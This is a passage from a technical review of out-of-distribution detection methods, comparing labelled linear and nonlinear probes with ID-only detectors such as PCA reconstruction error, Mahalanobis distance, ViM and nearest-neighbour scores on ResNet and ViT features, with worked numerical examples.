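Long and colleagues also offer a theory of which differences a trained classifier can detect. In the simplest version, the inputs of ID class i follow a normal distribution with mean μ_i and standard deviation 1 in every direction. The semantic difference space S is the span of the differences μ_i − μ_j, so with k classes it has at most k − 1 dimensions. The directions at right angles to S form the covariate space, in which all ID classes have the same mean.

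Long and colleagues analyse a linear classifier, softmax(Wx), trained with weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. Position along a covariate direction carries no information about the ID label. They show that, under their assumptions, the classification loss never pushes the weights along such a direction away from zero, so weight decay shrinks them at every step until they vanish. The result depends heavily on an assumption about the sign of a covariance between inputs and predicted probabilities, which they justify by intuition instead of proving.

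Long and colleagues therefore prove that if an ID class and an OOD class have means with the same projection onto S, the trained classifier gives both the same distribution of outputs, however far apart the classes are in the covariate space. Their more general theorem covers nonlinear models and limits how strongly the output can respond to covariate inputs as the training loss approaches zero. It assumes independent inputs and a constant derivative within the region considered, so they describe it as a conceptual extension and not a full account of deep networks.

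A simulation with four input dimensions agrees with the linear theorem. The four ID classes differ only in the first two dimensions. Three detectors had AUROCs between 49.5% and 51.6% when an OOD class differed from an ID class only in the other two dimensions, and between 73.2% and 79.5% when it also differed in the first two.

However, the theorem constrains the classifier's outputs, not its features. Long and colleagues deliberately left detectors that manipulate features out of the simulation. In one of their settings, the ID mean is (2, 2, 2, 2) and the OOD mean is (2, 2, −2, −2). The three detectors scored about 50%, but a linear probe on the same four inputs would have an AUROC above 99.99%, because the means are 5.7 standard deviations apart. We therefore cannot use the theorem to determine whether a hyperplane in z separates ID from OOD inputs, but we can use it to explain why a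 detector based on class scores may miss a difference that z contains.

Training can also remove a difference from z itself, since all the layers before the last one adapt to the task. To test this, Long and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on 100 dog breeds as separate classes, and another on the same 100 breeds merged into a single "dog" class alongside 99 non-dog classes. They tested 15 detectors on 26 breeds absent from both training sets. Every detector had an AUROC between 50.0% and 53.0% when the network was trained on merged breeds, while 13 of the 15 exceeded 70% when it was trained on separate breeds.

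The same pattern appeared when the labels described something different. A network trained to recognise 300 kinds of object gave AUROCs between 63.1% and 75.8% on new kinds of object. A network trained on the same images to recognise visual styles, such as painting or photograph, gave AUROCs between 49.3% and 52.4%.

Some of these detectors compare distances between features, so the failures are not limited to detectors that use class scores. The failures are consistent with features overlapping when the training task does not require the distinction, though a probe trained with labels on the merged-breed features would be a stronger test.

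### Linear and nonlinear probes on the same features

For their main measurement, Long and colleagues used a public ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and fitted a linear probe for each of eight other datasets. Each probe used half of its dataset and an equal number of ImageNet images, and the whole computation took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. They call the method the OOD Separability Probe. They then repeated the measurement using a two-layer neural network with 2,048 hidden units as the probe.

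Five of the datasets contain new classes. Of these, SSB-hard and NINCO are the difficult ones, and OpenImage-O is a varied collection of photographs. The other three datasets contain ImageNet classes under changed conditions. For example, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of these classes. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Dataset | Best of 10 ID-only detectors | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
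|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 77.2 | 96.8 | 98.6 |
| NINCO | 85.2 | 93.6 | 96.2 |
| Textures | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.6 |
| iNaturalist | 97.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| OpenImage-O | 93.8 | 97.1 | 98.4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.9 | 66.5 | 68.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 86.2 | 98.7 | 99.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 88.5 | 96.4 | 98.1 |

The linear probe scores above 93% on all five datasets with new classes, so the features of each OOD dataset, taken separately, are close to linearly separable from the ID features in this network. If a PCA detector fails on iNaturalist with this network, it does so even though a good separating hyperplane exists. The result also holds for a ViT-B/16, where the linear probe scored 62.4% on ImageNet-V2 and between 96.3% and 99.7% on the other seven datasets.

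The two-layer probe scores 0.1 to 2.6 points higher than the linear probe. On every dataset, the linear probe's lead over the best ID-only detector is at least two and a half times that gain. On SSB-hard, the linear probe scores 19.6 points above the best detector, and the two-layer probe adds another 1.8. Most of the detectors' shortfall there comes from lacking information about the OOD inputs, not from lacking a nonlinear boundary. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar gap between labelled probes and unsupervised scores in images, text and documents.

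Small gains in AUROC can still close much of the remaining gap to a perfect score. On SSB-hard, the linear probe falls 3.2 points short and the two-layer probe 1.4, so the curved boundary removes more than half of the shortfall. On NINCO, it removes about two fifths, from 6.4 points to 3.8. These features probably have some nonlinear structure, which could matter in an application that tolerates very few errors. But the gain from a curved boundary is too small to explain why ID-only detectors do so much worse.

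Both probes rank the datasets by difficulty in the same order, as Long and colleagues conclude, except that SSB-hard and OpenImage-O change places. They also call the scores robust to the amount of training data, which is true for most datasets. With 10% of each dataset for training, the linear score on Textures was 98.4% instead of 99.3%, but on NINCO it was 89.9% instead of 93.6%, and on ImageNet-V2 60.5% instead of 66.5%. The scores on NINCO and ImageNet-V2 were still rising at the largest training size, so the table probably slightly underestimates the linear scores for the harder datasets. The rise also suggests that the scores come from images outside the probe's training set, which the paper does not state outright, because a score on the training images would tend to fall as their number grew.

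The training labels also affect separability. When Long and colleagues merged ImageNet-1K's classes into broader categories and retrained, both the linear probe and the best detector did worse.

The linear probe trained for only 10 passes over the data at a single penalty strength, so it may not have reached its best solution. If it had not, part of the two-layer probe's advantage could come from faster fitting rather than a curved boundary.

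A comparison of probes on the activations of six language models, by Gao and colleagues, shows how large such an effect can be. The probes were tested on six datasets of text labelled for concepts such as sarcasm, not ID and OOD, so the results bear on the method of comparison and not on OOD detection itself. Averaged over layers, models and datasets, accuracy was 81.85% for a logistic regression with a tuned penalty and 81.88% for a kernel-based nonlinear probe called xRFM. A logistic regression with a fixed penalty was 3.52 points below the tuned one. Someone who compared xRFM only with the fixed-penalty version would have credited nonlinearity with about 3.5 points, nearly all of which came from tuning.

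One dataset, Cities, was a clear exception to the average. On it, the kernel-based probe had higher layer-average accuracy than the linear probe in all six models, by 1.2 to 3.5 points. So whether a linear probe is enough can depend on the distinction being tested, even within one set of features.

### Dividing a detector's error into parts

Li and colleagues used labelled probes to explain why one ID-only detector fails. They took two ResNets, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and two Vision Transformers, ViT-S/16 and the larger ViT-B/16, all trained on ImageNet-1K. The OOD sets were Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a difficult set drawn from classes in the larger ImageNet collection that do not overlap with ImageNet-1K. For each pair of network and OOD set, they trained a linear labelled probe, which they call an Oracle, and scored it on held-out features.

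The detector under study uses the Mahalanobis distance. It scores an input by

min over classes c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c and Σ is the covariance of the ID features. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which ID features vary little. Li and colleagues divide the detector's error, meaning the distance of its AUROC from 100%, into three parts:

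- **Indistinguishable features:** the amount by which the Oracle itself falls short of 100%.
- **Irrelevant features:** the amount by which the detector improves when it uses only the directions most useful for the given OOD set.
- **Other:** whatever remains.

To find the useful directions, they ran PCA on ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the detector its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average and, for the two ViTs, closed nearly the whole gap between the detector and the Oracle. The gain is somewhat inflated because the method uses the OOD data to pick the best of four results, but it supports the same diagnosis as the results on SSB-hard. Selecting components is a linear operation, so knowing which directions to keep was enough for a large improvement without any kernel mapping.

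That knowledge did not carry over from one OOD set to another. With ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but significantly worsened detection of Textures and iNaturalist. Tuning a monitor on one kind of unfamiliar input could therefore make it worse at detecting other kinds.

The part of the error that Li and colleagues attribute to indistinguishable features is less secure. A linear probe's shortfall limits only linear scores, and the Mahalanobis detector's score is nonlinear because it contains products of features. The shortfall therefore does not show that this part of the error is irreducible, as they describe it. In the earlier example of two bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 3, the Oracle would score 50% while the Mahalanobis distance scores 79.5%. The division would then assign 50 points to indistinguishable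 features, although the detector's whole error is only 20.5 points, and "other" would have to be −29.5.

Real features are much less extreme, and the two-layer probes of Long and colleagues give an idea of the size of the error. On ResNet-50 features, the linear shortfall on NINCO was 6.4 points, and a modest two-layer probe recovered 2.6 of them. Li and colleagues would have counted all 6.4 as irreducible. For difficult OOD sets, their estimate of the irreducible part may therefore be nearly twice the true value, or more, since a better probe might recover further points.

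The same caution applies to their largest network, ViT-G/14, a Vision Transformer trained on internet-scale data without class labels, which still had an Oracle shortfall of over 5 points on ImageNet-OOD. Overlap probably accounts for some of this shortfall, but a linear probe alone cannot measure how much. Their example of cats and dogs is also inconclusive, because the plot in which the two overlap shows only two principal components. Training a linear and a nonlinear probe on all the features, using labelled examples, would show whether the remaining components contain a usable difference.

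### How far a hyperplane transfers

In *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Du, Sun and Li (2024) compare how linearly separable ID and OOD features are when the features are learned with ID class labels and without them. They measure this with the linear probing error, the smallest share of ID and OOD features that any linear classifier puts in the wrong group.

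Their theory represents the ID images and their altered copies, such as crops and blurred versions, as points in a network. Two points are strongly linked if they are likely to come from the same original image, and class labels add links between images of the same class. The features come from the main eigenvectors of the matrix of link strengths, and an OOD image's features depend on its similarity to the ID images. Du and colleagues derive a lower limit on how much the labels reduce the probing error. This limit grows with the similarity between OOD and ID images, so labels should help most with near-OOD inputs. However, the result compares upper bounds on the errors with and without labels, not the errors themselves.

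In a small simulation with three ID classes of 40 points each, labels reduced the probing error from 0.09 to 0 when the OOD class was close to the ID classes. When the OOD class was distant, the error was already 0 without labels.

The definition measures the error on the same points used to minimize it, so Cover's theorem applies. With no more points than features, the error would usually be zero for any labels. The experiments avoid this problem by testing on held-out data. Du and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, whose z has 512 numbers, on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, then fitted a linear probe on 75% of each OOD set and tested it on the rest. Their AUROC and FPR95 results are safer to rely on than their probing errors. One value in the probing error column is 1.05, which is impossible for a share of misclassified points, so the column must contain some other quantity.

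On the five far-OOD sets, AUROC was at least 99.2% with or without labels, so there was again almost no room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set, labels raised AUROC from 85.9% to 89.0%, which is still clearly short of perfect linear separation. Du and colleagues did not fit a nonlinear probe to the same split, so it is unclear whether the in-distribution and CIFAR-10 features overlap or could be separated by a curved boundary.

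They also repeated the test with a probe trained to separate CIFAR-100 from 300,000 random images, and applied the resulting hyperplane to the other OOD sets. For the network trained with labels, AUROC dropped from 89.0% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.99% to 85.0% on Places365. The false positive rates changed even more, with FPR95 rising from 0.07% to 68.7% on the house numbers of SVHN and from 0.24% to 86.4% on Textures. The network was the same in both tests, so for each far-OOD set there was still a hyperplane that separated it almost perfectly from CIFAR-100, but the probe trained on random images found a different one.

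## Fitting linear detectors on in-distribution data alone

A probe trained on labelled ID and OOD features learns where the OOD features lie. Because a deployed detector has no OOD examples, it can only describe the region that ID features occupy and reject whatever falls outside. The simplest descriptions use means, covariances and flat subspaces. Poor results from PCA, one such method, led Fang and colleagues to propose that ID and OOD features are linearly inseparable.

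### Distance from a subspace

The PCA detector of Fang and colleagues uses the covariance matrix of the ID training features, which measures how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, to compute the directions it keeps. Its score is again the reconstruction error e(z) = ‖P(z − μ)‖, where P removes the kept directions.

Suppose a network has three features, and six training images give the vectors (13, 4, 2), (1, 4, 2), (7, 7, 2), (7, 1, 2), (7, 4, 4) and (7, 4, 0). Their mean is (7, 4, 2). The squared deviations sum to 72 along the first axis, 18 along the second and 8 along the third. The products of deviations along different axes sum to zero, so the principal directions are the axes themselves. Keeping the first two retains 90/98, or 92%, of the variation, and the reconstruction error is the deviation along the third axis.

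A new ID image has the features (13, 4, 4), which differ from the mean by (6, 0, 2). Projecting this difference onto the kept plane gives (6, 0, 0) and leaves an error of 2. An OOD image has the features (5, 3, 1), which differ from the mean by (−2, −1, −1), and the projection leaves an error of only 1. PCA therefore ranks the OOD image as more typical of the ID data than the new ID image.

Early experiments showed little sign of such mistakes. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) concluded from tests on image data that the reconstruction error of a network's features was a very effective confidence score.

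### Distance from the class means

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed the Mahalanobis distance as a detection score, one that Li and colleagues later analysed with labelled probes. The method computes a mean μ_c for each class, subtracts the class mean from each training feature vector, and pools the results into one shared covariance matrix Σ.

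Their justification starts from the classifier. If every class had normally distributed features with the same covariance, the comparison of two classes a and b would depend on

(z − μ_a)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_a) − (z − μ_b)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ_b) = −2(μ_a − μ_b)ᵀΣ⁻¹z + constant.

The quadratic term zᵀΣ⁻¹z appears in both distances and cancels, so the boundary between the classes is flat, as it is in a network's last layer. Lee and colleagues reasoned that a trained network's features might therefore be normally distributed. They found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network's own predictions.

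However, that accuracy is weak evidence for the detector. The detector uses the distance itself, including the quadratic term that cancels in comparisons between classes. A network's class boundaries can be correct even if the distances don't help detect unfamiliar inputs.

The first results were still strong. With a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers (SVHN) as the OOD set, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 93.9% and an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 89.9% and 67.5% for the highest softmax probability. Changing each image slightly to raise its score and taking a weighted sum of the scores from several layers brought AUROC to 99.1% and FPR95 to 3.6%. Most of the reduction in FPR95 therefore came from these two additions rather than from the distance in the final features.

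### Combining a residual with the class scores

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) combines a subspace score with the class scores. The last layer of a ResNet-50 turns 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores, so at least 1,048 directions in the feature space have no effect on those scores. A difference along one of these directions can still help detect an OOD input.

ViM first moves the origin of the feature space to a point o, chosen so that the class scores become W(z − o) without a constant. It fits a subspace through o to the ID training features and measures the length of the part of z − o that lies outside it. This length, called the residual, is a reconstruction error measured from o instead of the mean. ViM multiplies the residual by a constant α, adds the result to the list of class scores as if it belonged to an extra class, and applies softmax. The probability of the extra class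 is the OOD score, and it ranks inputs in the same order as

α × residual − log Σ exp(class scores).

The logarithm is the energy score, an established detection score that is higher for inputs with large class scores. The constant α puts the residual and the energy score on the same scale. If the highest class score averages 20 on training images and the residual averages 5, then α is 4. An input with a residual of 6 and an energy score of 15 gets 4 × 6 − 15 = 9. An input with a residual of 5 and an energy score of 21 gets 4 × 5 − 21 = −1, and this lower result means it is more similar to the training data.

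On a BiT network, a variant of ResNet, Wang and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD sets, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier method.

### The failure on ImageNet-1K

PCA alone did much worse when Fang and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, with an average FPR95 of 84.41% and an average AUROC of 57.46%. The table compares its results with those they list for the related scores, in per cent.

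| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, FPR95 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 46.2 | 84.4 |
| PCA, AUROC | 52.0 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 87.8 | 57.5 |
| Mahalanobis, AUROC | 52.7 | 42.4 | 41.8 | 85.0 | 55.5 |
| ViM, AUROC | 87.1 | 81.7 | 77.8 | 96.7 | 85.8 |
| Energy, AUROC | 90.0 | 85.9 | 82.9 | 86.0 | 86.2 |

PCA's performance varies widely across OOD datasets, which the averages obscure. It detects textures fairly well but is no better than guessing on plants and scenes. On SUN and Places, its AUROC is below 50%, which means that OOD images usually had smaller errors than ID images.

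The Mahalanobis distance has almost the same profile, although the version that Fang and colleagues describe combines several layers. ViM also fits the pattern, since adding the residual to the energy score raises AUROC by almost 11 points on Textures and lowers it by 3 to 5 points on the other three sets. But the pattern doesn't hold for every network. With MobileNet, the Mahalanobis distance does worst on Textures.

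The iNaturalist result is the most informative. Long and colleagues' linear probe separated iNaturalist from ImageNet with an AUROC of 99.8%, 48 points higher than the PCA detector's. Both used features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. The two experiments may not have used identical weights or images, but such differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A hyperplane can separate these groups almost perfectly, yet the PCA detector failed to distinguish them.

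### Short vectors at wide angles

Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain the failure by splitting the error into two factors:

e(z) = ‖z − μ‖ × sin θ,

where θ is the angle between the centred feature vector z − μ and its projection onto the subspace. On all four OOD sets the angle tended to be larger for OOD images, as one would hope. But the length ‖z − μ‖ tended to be larger for ID images, and the two effects worked against each other. The three-feature example shows how. The OOD vector makes a wider angle with the plane (24° compared with 18°), but the ID vector is 2.6 times as long, so the ID error is larger.

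Guan and colleagues also estimated the average squared length of the feature vectors, modelling each feature with a skewed bell curve. To avoid favouring their own explanation, they compared a lower bound for ID images with upper bounds for OOD images. The ID bound was still higher, at 393, compared with 388 for Textures, 370 for iNaturalist, 335 for SUN and 334 for Places. The square roots of these bounds imply that typical OOD vectors are shorter than ID vectors by at least about 8% on SUN and Places, 3% on iNaturalist and 0.6% on Textures. PCA does worst on the two sets with the largest difference in length and best on the set with the smallest. This pattern supports their explanation, but four OOD sets are too few to prove the link, and the angles also differ between sets.

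They do not explain why OOD features vary less. Neural collapse may partly explain it. Training pushes the ID class means away from the overall mean, and the features of an image that matches no class well may not lie as far from the overall mean in any of those directions.

In their later paper, Fang and colleagues blame the centring step instead. They argue that because ID and OOD features have different lengths, their means differ, so subtracting the ID mean from OOD features gives misleading projections. The algebra does not support this as an explanation for small OOD errors. With the same P, averaging over OOD inputs gives

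mean of ‖P(z − μ)‖² = mean of ‖P(z − μ_OOD)‖² + ‖P(μ_OOD − μ)‖².

The last term is the effect of centring on the ID mean rather than the OOD mean. It is never negative, so it can only raise the average squared error of OOD inputs, which should help a detector that flags inputs with large errors. A hyperplane can also use the difference between the means to help separate ID from OOD inputs.

If differences in length cause the problem, dividing by length should reduce it. Guan and colleagues propose the score

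r(z) = e(z) / ‖z‖.

In the three-feature example, r is 0.14 for the ID image and 0.17 for the OOD image, so the ranking is now correct. On real features, the division made OOD scores larger than ID scores on average. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) repeats this analysis and includes the divided score among its detectors.

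Guan and colleagues found that r alone still separated the groups only weakly, so they multiplied the energy score by 1 − r. This lowered the average FPR95 from 58.4% to 49.5%. Most of the improvement came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 53.7% to 29.3%, while on Places it fell by less than one point. Their best result also used ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before computing the energy score. Multiplying the ReAct score by 1 − r lowered its average FPR95 from 31.4% to 18.7%. These fused scores are useful detectors, but they are weak evidence about the subspace itself because much of their performance comes from the class scores.

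Correcting for length fixes the reversed ranking, but the PCA error still performs far worse than a labelled probe. Reversing the score would only raise 44.9% to 55.1%, which is also far below the probe, so the detector must be missing something else.

### A shift in an unknown direction

One thing it lacks is the direction in which OOD features differ. Vishnu Bindu Balachandran, the sole author of *Decodable but Not Detectable*, proves a proposition about this for normally distributed features. Suppose ID and OOD features have the same covariance Σ and their means differ by a vector Δ. If a detector fits a normal distribution to the ID features and scores by Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC depends on Δ only through the length

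√(ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ),

which is the size of the shift measured in standard deviations. The orientation of the shift makes no difference. Dividing each direction by its standard deviation turns the ID distribution into a round cloud, and distance from the centre of a round cloud is the same on every side.

A two-dimensional example shows how much fitting a detector on ID data alone can lower AUROC. Suppose ID features have a standard deviation of 10 in a wide direction and 1 in a narrow one. OOD features have the same spread, but their mean is shifted by two standard deviations, which is either 20 in the wide direction or 2 in the narrow one. The AUROCs are as follows.

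| OOD shift | Hyperplane across the shift | Mahalanobis distance | Ordinary distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 in the wide direction | 92.1% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| 2 in the narrow direction | 92.1% | 81.6% | about 53% |

The Mahalanobis distance gives the same result for both shifts, as the proposition requires, and it is 10.5 points below the hyperplane each time.

As in the earlier example with 2,048 features, the Mahalanobis distance includes random variation from every direction, so the shift needed for detection grows with the number of directions. In two dimensions, the distance reaches an AUROC of 90% when the shift is about 2.5 standard deviations. In 2,048 dimensions, the shift has to be about 11 standard deviations, which is large enough for a hyperplane to separate the groups almost without error. An ID-only detector can therefore detect very large shifts well but miss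 moderate ones that are easy to detect with labels.

The proposition does not fully explain the ImageNet results. With equal covariances, a shift moves OOD features further out on average, so AUROC cannot fall below 50%. The scores of about 45% on SUN and Places also require OOD features to be less spread out than ID features, as Guan and colleagues found. On these features, a smaller spread and an unknown direction probably occur together.

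The last column of the table is also relevant to the choice between Mahalanobis distance and ordinary distance. Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, a step called whitening. Whitening loses 4 points if the shift is in the wide direction and gains almost 30 if it is in the narrow one. We can learn from ID data which directions are wide, but not which direction the shift will be in.

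Balachandran argues that whitening does harm when the shift lies mostly in wide directions. If the shift is 20 in the wide direction and 1 in the narrow one, the narrow direction contributes 1 of the 401 units of squared length, or 0.25%. After whitening, the squared shift is 400/100 + 1/1 = 5, and the narrow direction contributes 20% of it. In four real settings, Balachandran found that the narrowest tenth of the directions carried at most 0.5% of the squared shift before whitening and between 9% and 27% after.

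A large share for a narrow direction is not necessarily wasteful, because a shift of one standard deviation is evidence even there, and a labelled linear probe would use it too. Whitening is harmful when a narrow direction contains no shift and so adds only noise, or when there are too few data to estimate a very small variance accurately.

Balachandran tested the argument by moving gradually from full whitening to ordinary distance. AUROC rose in four of six settings, by up to 7.7 points, and fell by 1 and 3 points in the other two. This mixed result is consistent with the idea that the better choice depends on where the OOD inputs lie.

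### A trained class labelled as OOD

These whitening tests used a signature of 77 numbers for each input, not penultimate features. The detector Balachandran was auditing produces this signature by switching off a transformer's attention heads in 25 patterns and summarising how the output vector responds. It then scores the signature by Mahalanobis distance.

On a benchmark of scanned documents, this detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, although a linear probe trained with labels on the same signatures separated the groups perfectly in all five runs. The low AUROC came from a mistake in the benchmark split: memos, the class meant to be out-of-distribution, were in both the network's training data and the data used to fit the detector. The benchmark therefore counted the detector as wrong when it correctly treated memos as in-distribution.

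Balachandran retrained the network without memos, and the AUROC on memos rose to 91.1%. Removing three other document classes from training, one at a time, gave AUROCs between 81.8% and 89.1%. The correction, including further tests on newsgroup posts, required training 35 new models.

The mistake suggested a controlled experiment on penultimate features. Balachandran trained ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, starting from ImageNet weights, which gave four networks. On these, 52 settings compared a labelled linear probe with the better of two ID-only detectors, the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest training features. The settings were of three kinds:

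- **Leaked class (20 settings).** The "OOD" inputs belong to classes that the network was trained on, and their training examples also help fit the detector.
- **Excluded class (20 settings).** The network and the "OOD" classes are the same, but the detector is fitted without them.
- **Other dataset (12 settings).** The OOD inputs come from a different dataset.

The probe had an AUROC of at least 94% in all 52 settings. The AUROC of the ID-only detectors ranged from 25% to 78% with leaked classes and from 81% to nearly 100% with excluded ones. For one class of CIFAR-10 on ResNet-50, the better ID-only detector's AUROC rose from 25.1% to 99.0% when the class's examples were left out of the fit, while the probe's stayed at 99.8%.

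The two conditions use the same network, images and features, so the groups are arranged identically in feature space. Only the data used to fit the detector change. A detector can therefore perform far below chance on features that a hyperplane separates almost perfectly, and changing the fitting data can restore its performance without any nonlinear mapping.

The probe results are less informative than one might expect from 52 settings. In 40 of them, the "OOD" class is one the network had learned to tell apart from the others, and training pushes such classes towards linear separability anyway. Only 12 settings test unfamiliar data, and the eight with house numbers or textures are easy. That leaves the four pairings of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for which AUROC is given in per cent.

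| Network | Trained on | OOD set | Linear probe | Better ID-only detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 97.1 | 97.0 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 63.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 97.7 | 91.9 |

A large gap appears in only one of the four. Balachandran points out that the settings are also not independent, because they reuse four networks and the repeated runs change only how the probe's data are split. The experiment shows that the gap between a probe and an ID-only detector can be large, but not how common large gaps are.

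Balachandran used this pattern to flag benchmarks as possibly contaminated when the probe AUROC was at least 95% and the ID-only AUROC was below 65%. The rule detected 18 of the 20 leaks and wrongly flagged one of the 32 clean settings, the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10.

An audit of 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets, on the same four networks, again flagged only that pair. Half of the 24 pairs were already among the 52 settings, so this is the same false alarm. The probe's lead over the better ID-only detector was under 3 points on 14 of the pairs and over 10 points on six. In one of the six, the OOD images were handwritten digits, which should be very different from the CIFAR-100 images the ViT was trained on. The probe separated the two datasets perfectly, while the better ID-only detector reached 75.3%.

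Three more of the six involve STL-10, a set of photographs that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Most STL-10 images therefore belong to classes that the two CIFAR-10 networks were trained on, yet the probe separated them from CIFAR-10 perfectly. It must have used some difference between the collections other than object class. An ID-only score of about 80% may be reasonable there, and part of the probe's lead does not come from unfamiliar classes that the ID-only detector missed.

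The phrase in the paper's title refers to another set of results, from 19 clean settings covering images, text and documents. There the labelled probe takes the 77-number signature as input instead of the penultimate features, so its AUROCs of 87% to 100% do not measure the linear separability of z. Some of the ID-only detectors in the comparison use the network's output vector directly. In one setting, such a detector beats the probe by 2.1 points, which is possible because the two use different information.

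The gap in these settings is also often small. It is 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, between 2 and 10 points for most of the harder cases, and 28.7 points for one newsgroup about Macintosh hardware. An earlier version of the paper reported that the gap grows as OOD inputs get closer to the ID data, with a correlation of −0.79. Balachandran retracts this claim because the measure of closeness was itself the score of an ID-only detector. With an independent measure, the correlation is −0.035.

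### What a near-chance score leaves open

The PCA result on ResNet-50 is evidence against the subspace claim. But to infer linear inseparability from it, we must also assume that a detector fitted on ID data would have found a separating hyperplane if one existed. Balachandran's comparison of leaked and excluded classes contradicts that assumption on real features, and the example with two directions shows why it fails even in an ideal case.

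A poor score from a detector fitted on ID data alone isn't evidence that a good hyperplane exists, either. PCA is near chance on iNaturalist although a good hyperplane exists. The Mahalanobis distance was also near chance on Li and colleagues' dogs, but the more likely cause there is that ID and OOD features overlap. A better detector could fix the failure on iNaturalist but probably not the one on dogs. Telling the two cases apart requires labelled OOD examples.

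Missing information about OOD inputs is therefore a serious alternative to nonlinearity as an explanation, and the two lead to different predictions. If the detector lacks information, using OOD data to choose its directions should help even when the score keeps its form. Li and colleagues found that this helped when they selected directions for the Mahalanobis distance. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) similarly uses auxiliary outliers to learn the subspace for the reconstruction error. If nonlinearity were the main obstacle, a linear probe trained with labels should fail too, but on ResNet-50 it does not.

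## Applying a kernel mapping to the features

PCA failed on ResNet-50 features partly because OOD feature vectors tend to be short, and a short vector has a small reconstruction error even when it points in an unusual direction. Fang and colleagues therefore transform the features before applying PCA. Their simpler detector, CoP (cosine mapping followed by PCA), scales every feature vector to length 1. Their main detector, CoRP, adds a mapping that approximates a Gaussian kernel. Both are ID-only detectors, so they can't learn in which direction OOD features will differ, and the mappings only change how distance from the ID data is measured.

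### Kernel PCA as a novelty detector

Bernhard Schölkopf, Alexander Smola and Klaus-Robert Müller introduced kernel PCA in 1997. It runs ordinary PCA on mapped vectors Φ(z) instead of z, so a flat subspace of the mapped space can correspond to a curved surface in the original space. The calculation needs only kernel values between pairs of points, so Φ can have infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖a − b‖²), described earlier as the RBF kernel. Its bandwidth parameter γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

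*Kernel PCA for novelty detection* (Hoffmann, 2007) turned the method into a detector that scores each input by the squared distance between Φ(z) and the subspace fitted to the training data. The detector performed competitively on handwritten digits, breast-cancer cell data and two-dimensional test patterns. The patterns included a spiral and a combination of a ring, a line and a square, neither of which a single straight line can describe. PyOD, a Python library for outlier detection, includes an implementation.

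The Gaussian kernel gives every point a similarity of 1 with itself, so every Φ(z) has length 1. If an input lies far from all training points, its kernel values with them are close to 0, so its mapped vector is nearly perpendicular to theirs. The fitted subspace cannot reproduce this vector, so the error is about 1 or slightly more. An input surrounded by training points has a smaller error. The accepted region can therefore follow a ring of training points and exclude its centre, which plain PCA cannot do.

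### Nearest neighbours on unit-length features

Fang and colleagues took their kernels from a detector that already worked, rather than choosing them by studying the shape of the features directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) introduced this detector, which scales all penultimate features to length 1 and scores a new input by the distance to its k-th nearest ID training vector. On ImageNet-1K, k is 1,000.

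This distance is an inverse measure of density, because a ball around the new vector must be larger to contain 1,000 training vectors if the region is sparse. The method doesn't assume that the classes are normally distributed. Sun and colleagues tested that assumption and rejected it for their features.

Scaling the features to unit length was essential. On an ImageNet-1K network trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, omitting this step raised the average FPR95 by 61 percentage points, from 38.5% to more than 99%. The detector then accepted nearly all OOD inputs, which is worse than random guessing.

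A small calculation shows how length can cause this. Suppose two ID vectors have length 20 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, and an OOD vector has length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the first ID vector. The squared distances from the first ID vector are

- 20² + 20² − 2 × 20 × 20 × 0.5 = 400 to the other ID vector, and
- 20² + 10² − 2 × 20 × 10 × 0.4 = 340 to the OOD vector.

The OOD vector is nearer even though it points in a less similar direction. After scaling, the ID vector is nearer, with a squared distance of 1 compared with 1.2 for the OOD vector. Plain PCA fails for a similar reason.

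Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding this distance matches an estimate of the best possible classifier if OOD features are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense ID region. This assumption takes the place of the missing OOD examples. It rules out OOD features that fall among ID features and treats all directions away from the ID data alike.

### The two mappings

CoP keeps the first ingredient of the nearest-neighbour detector. Its mapping is

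Φ(z) = z / ‖z‖,

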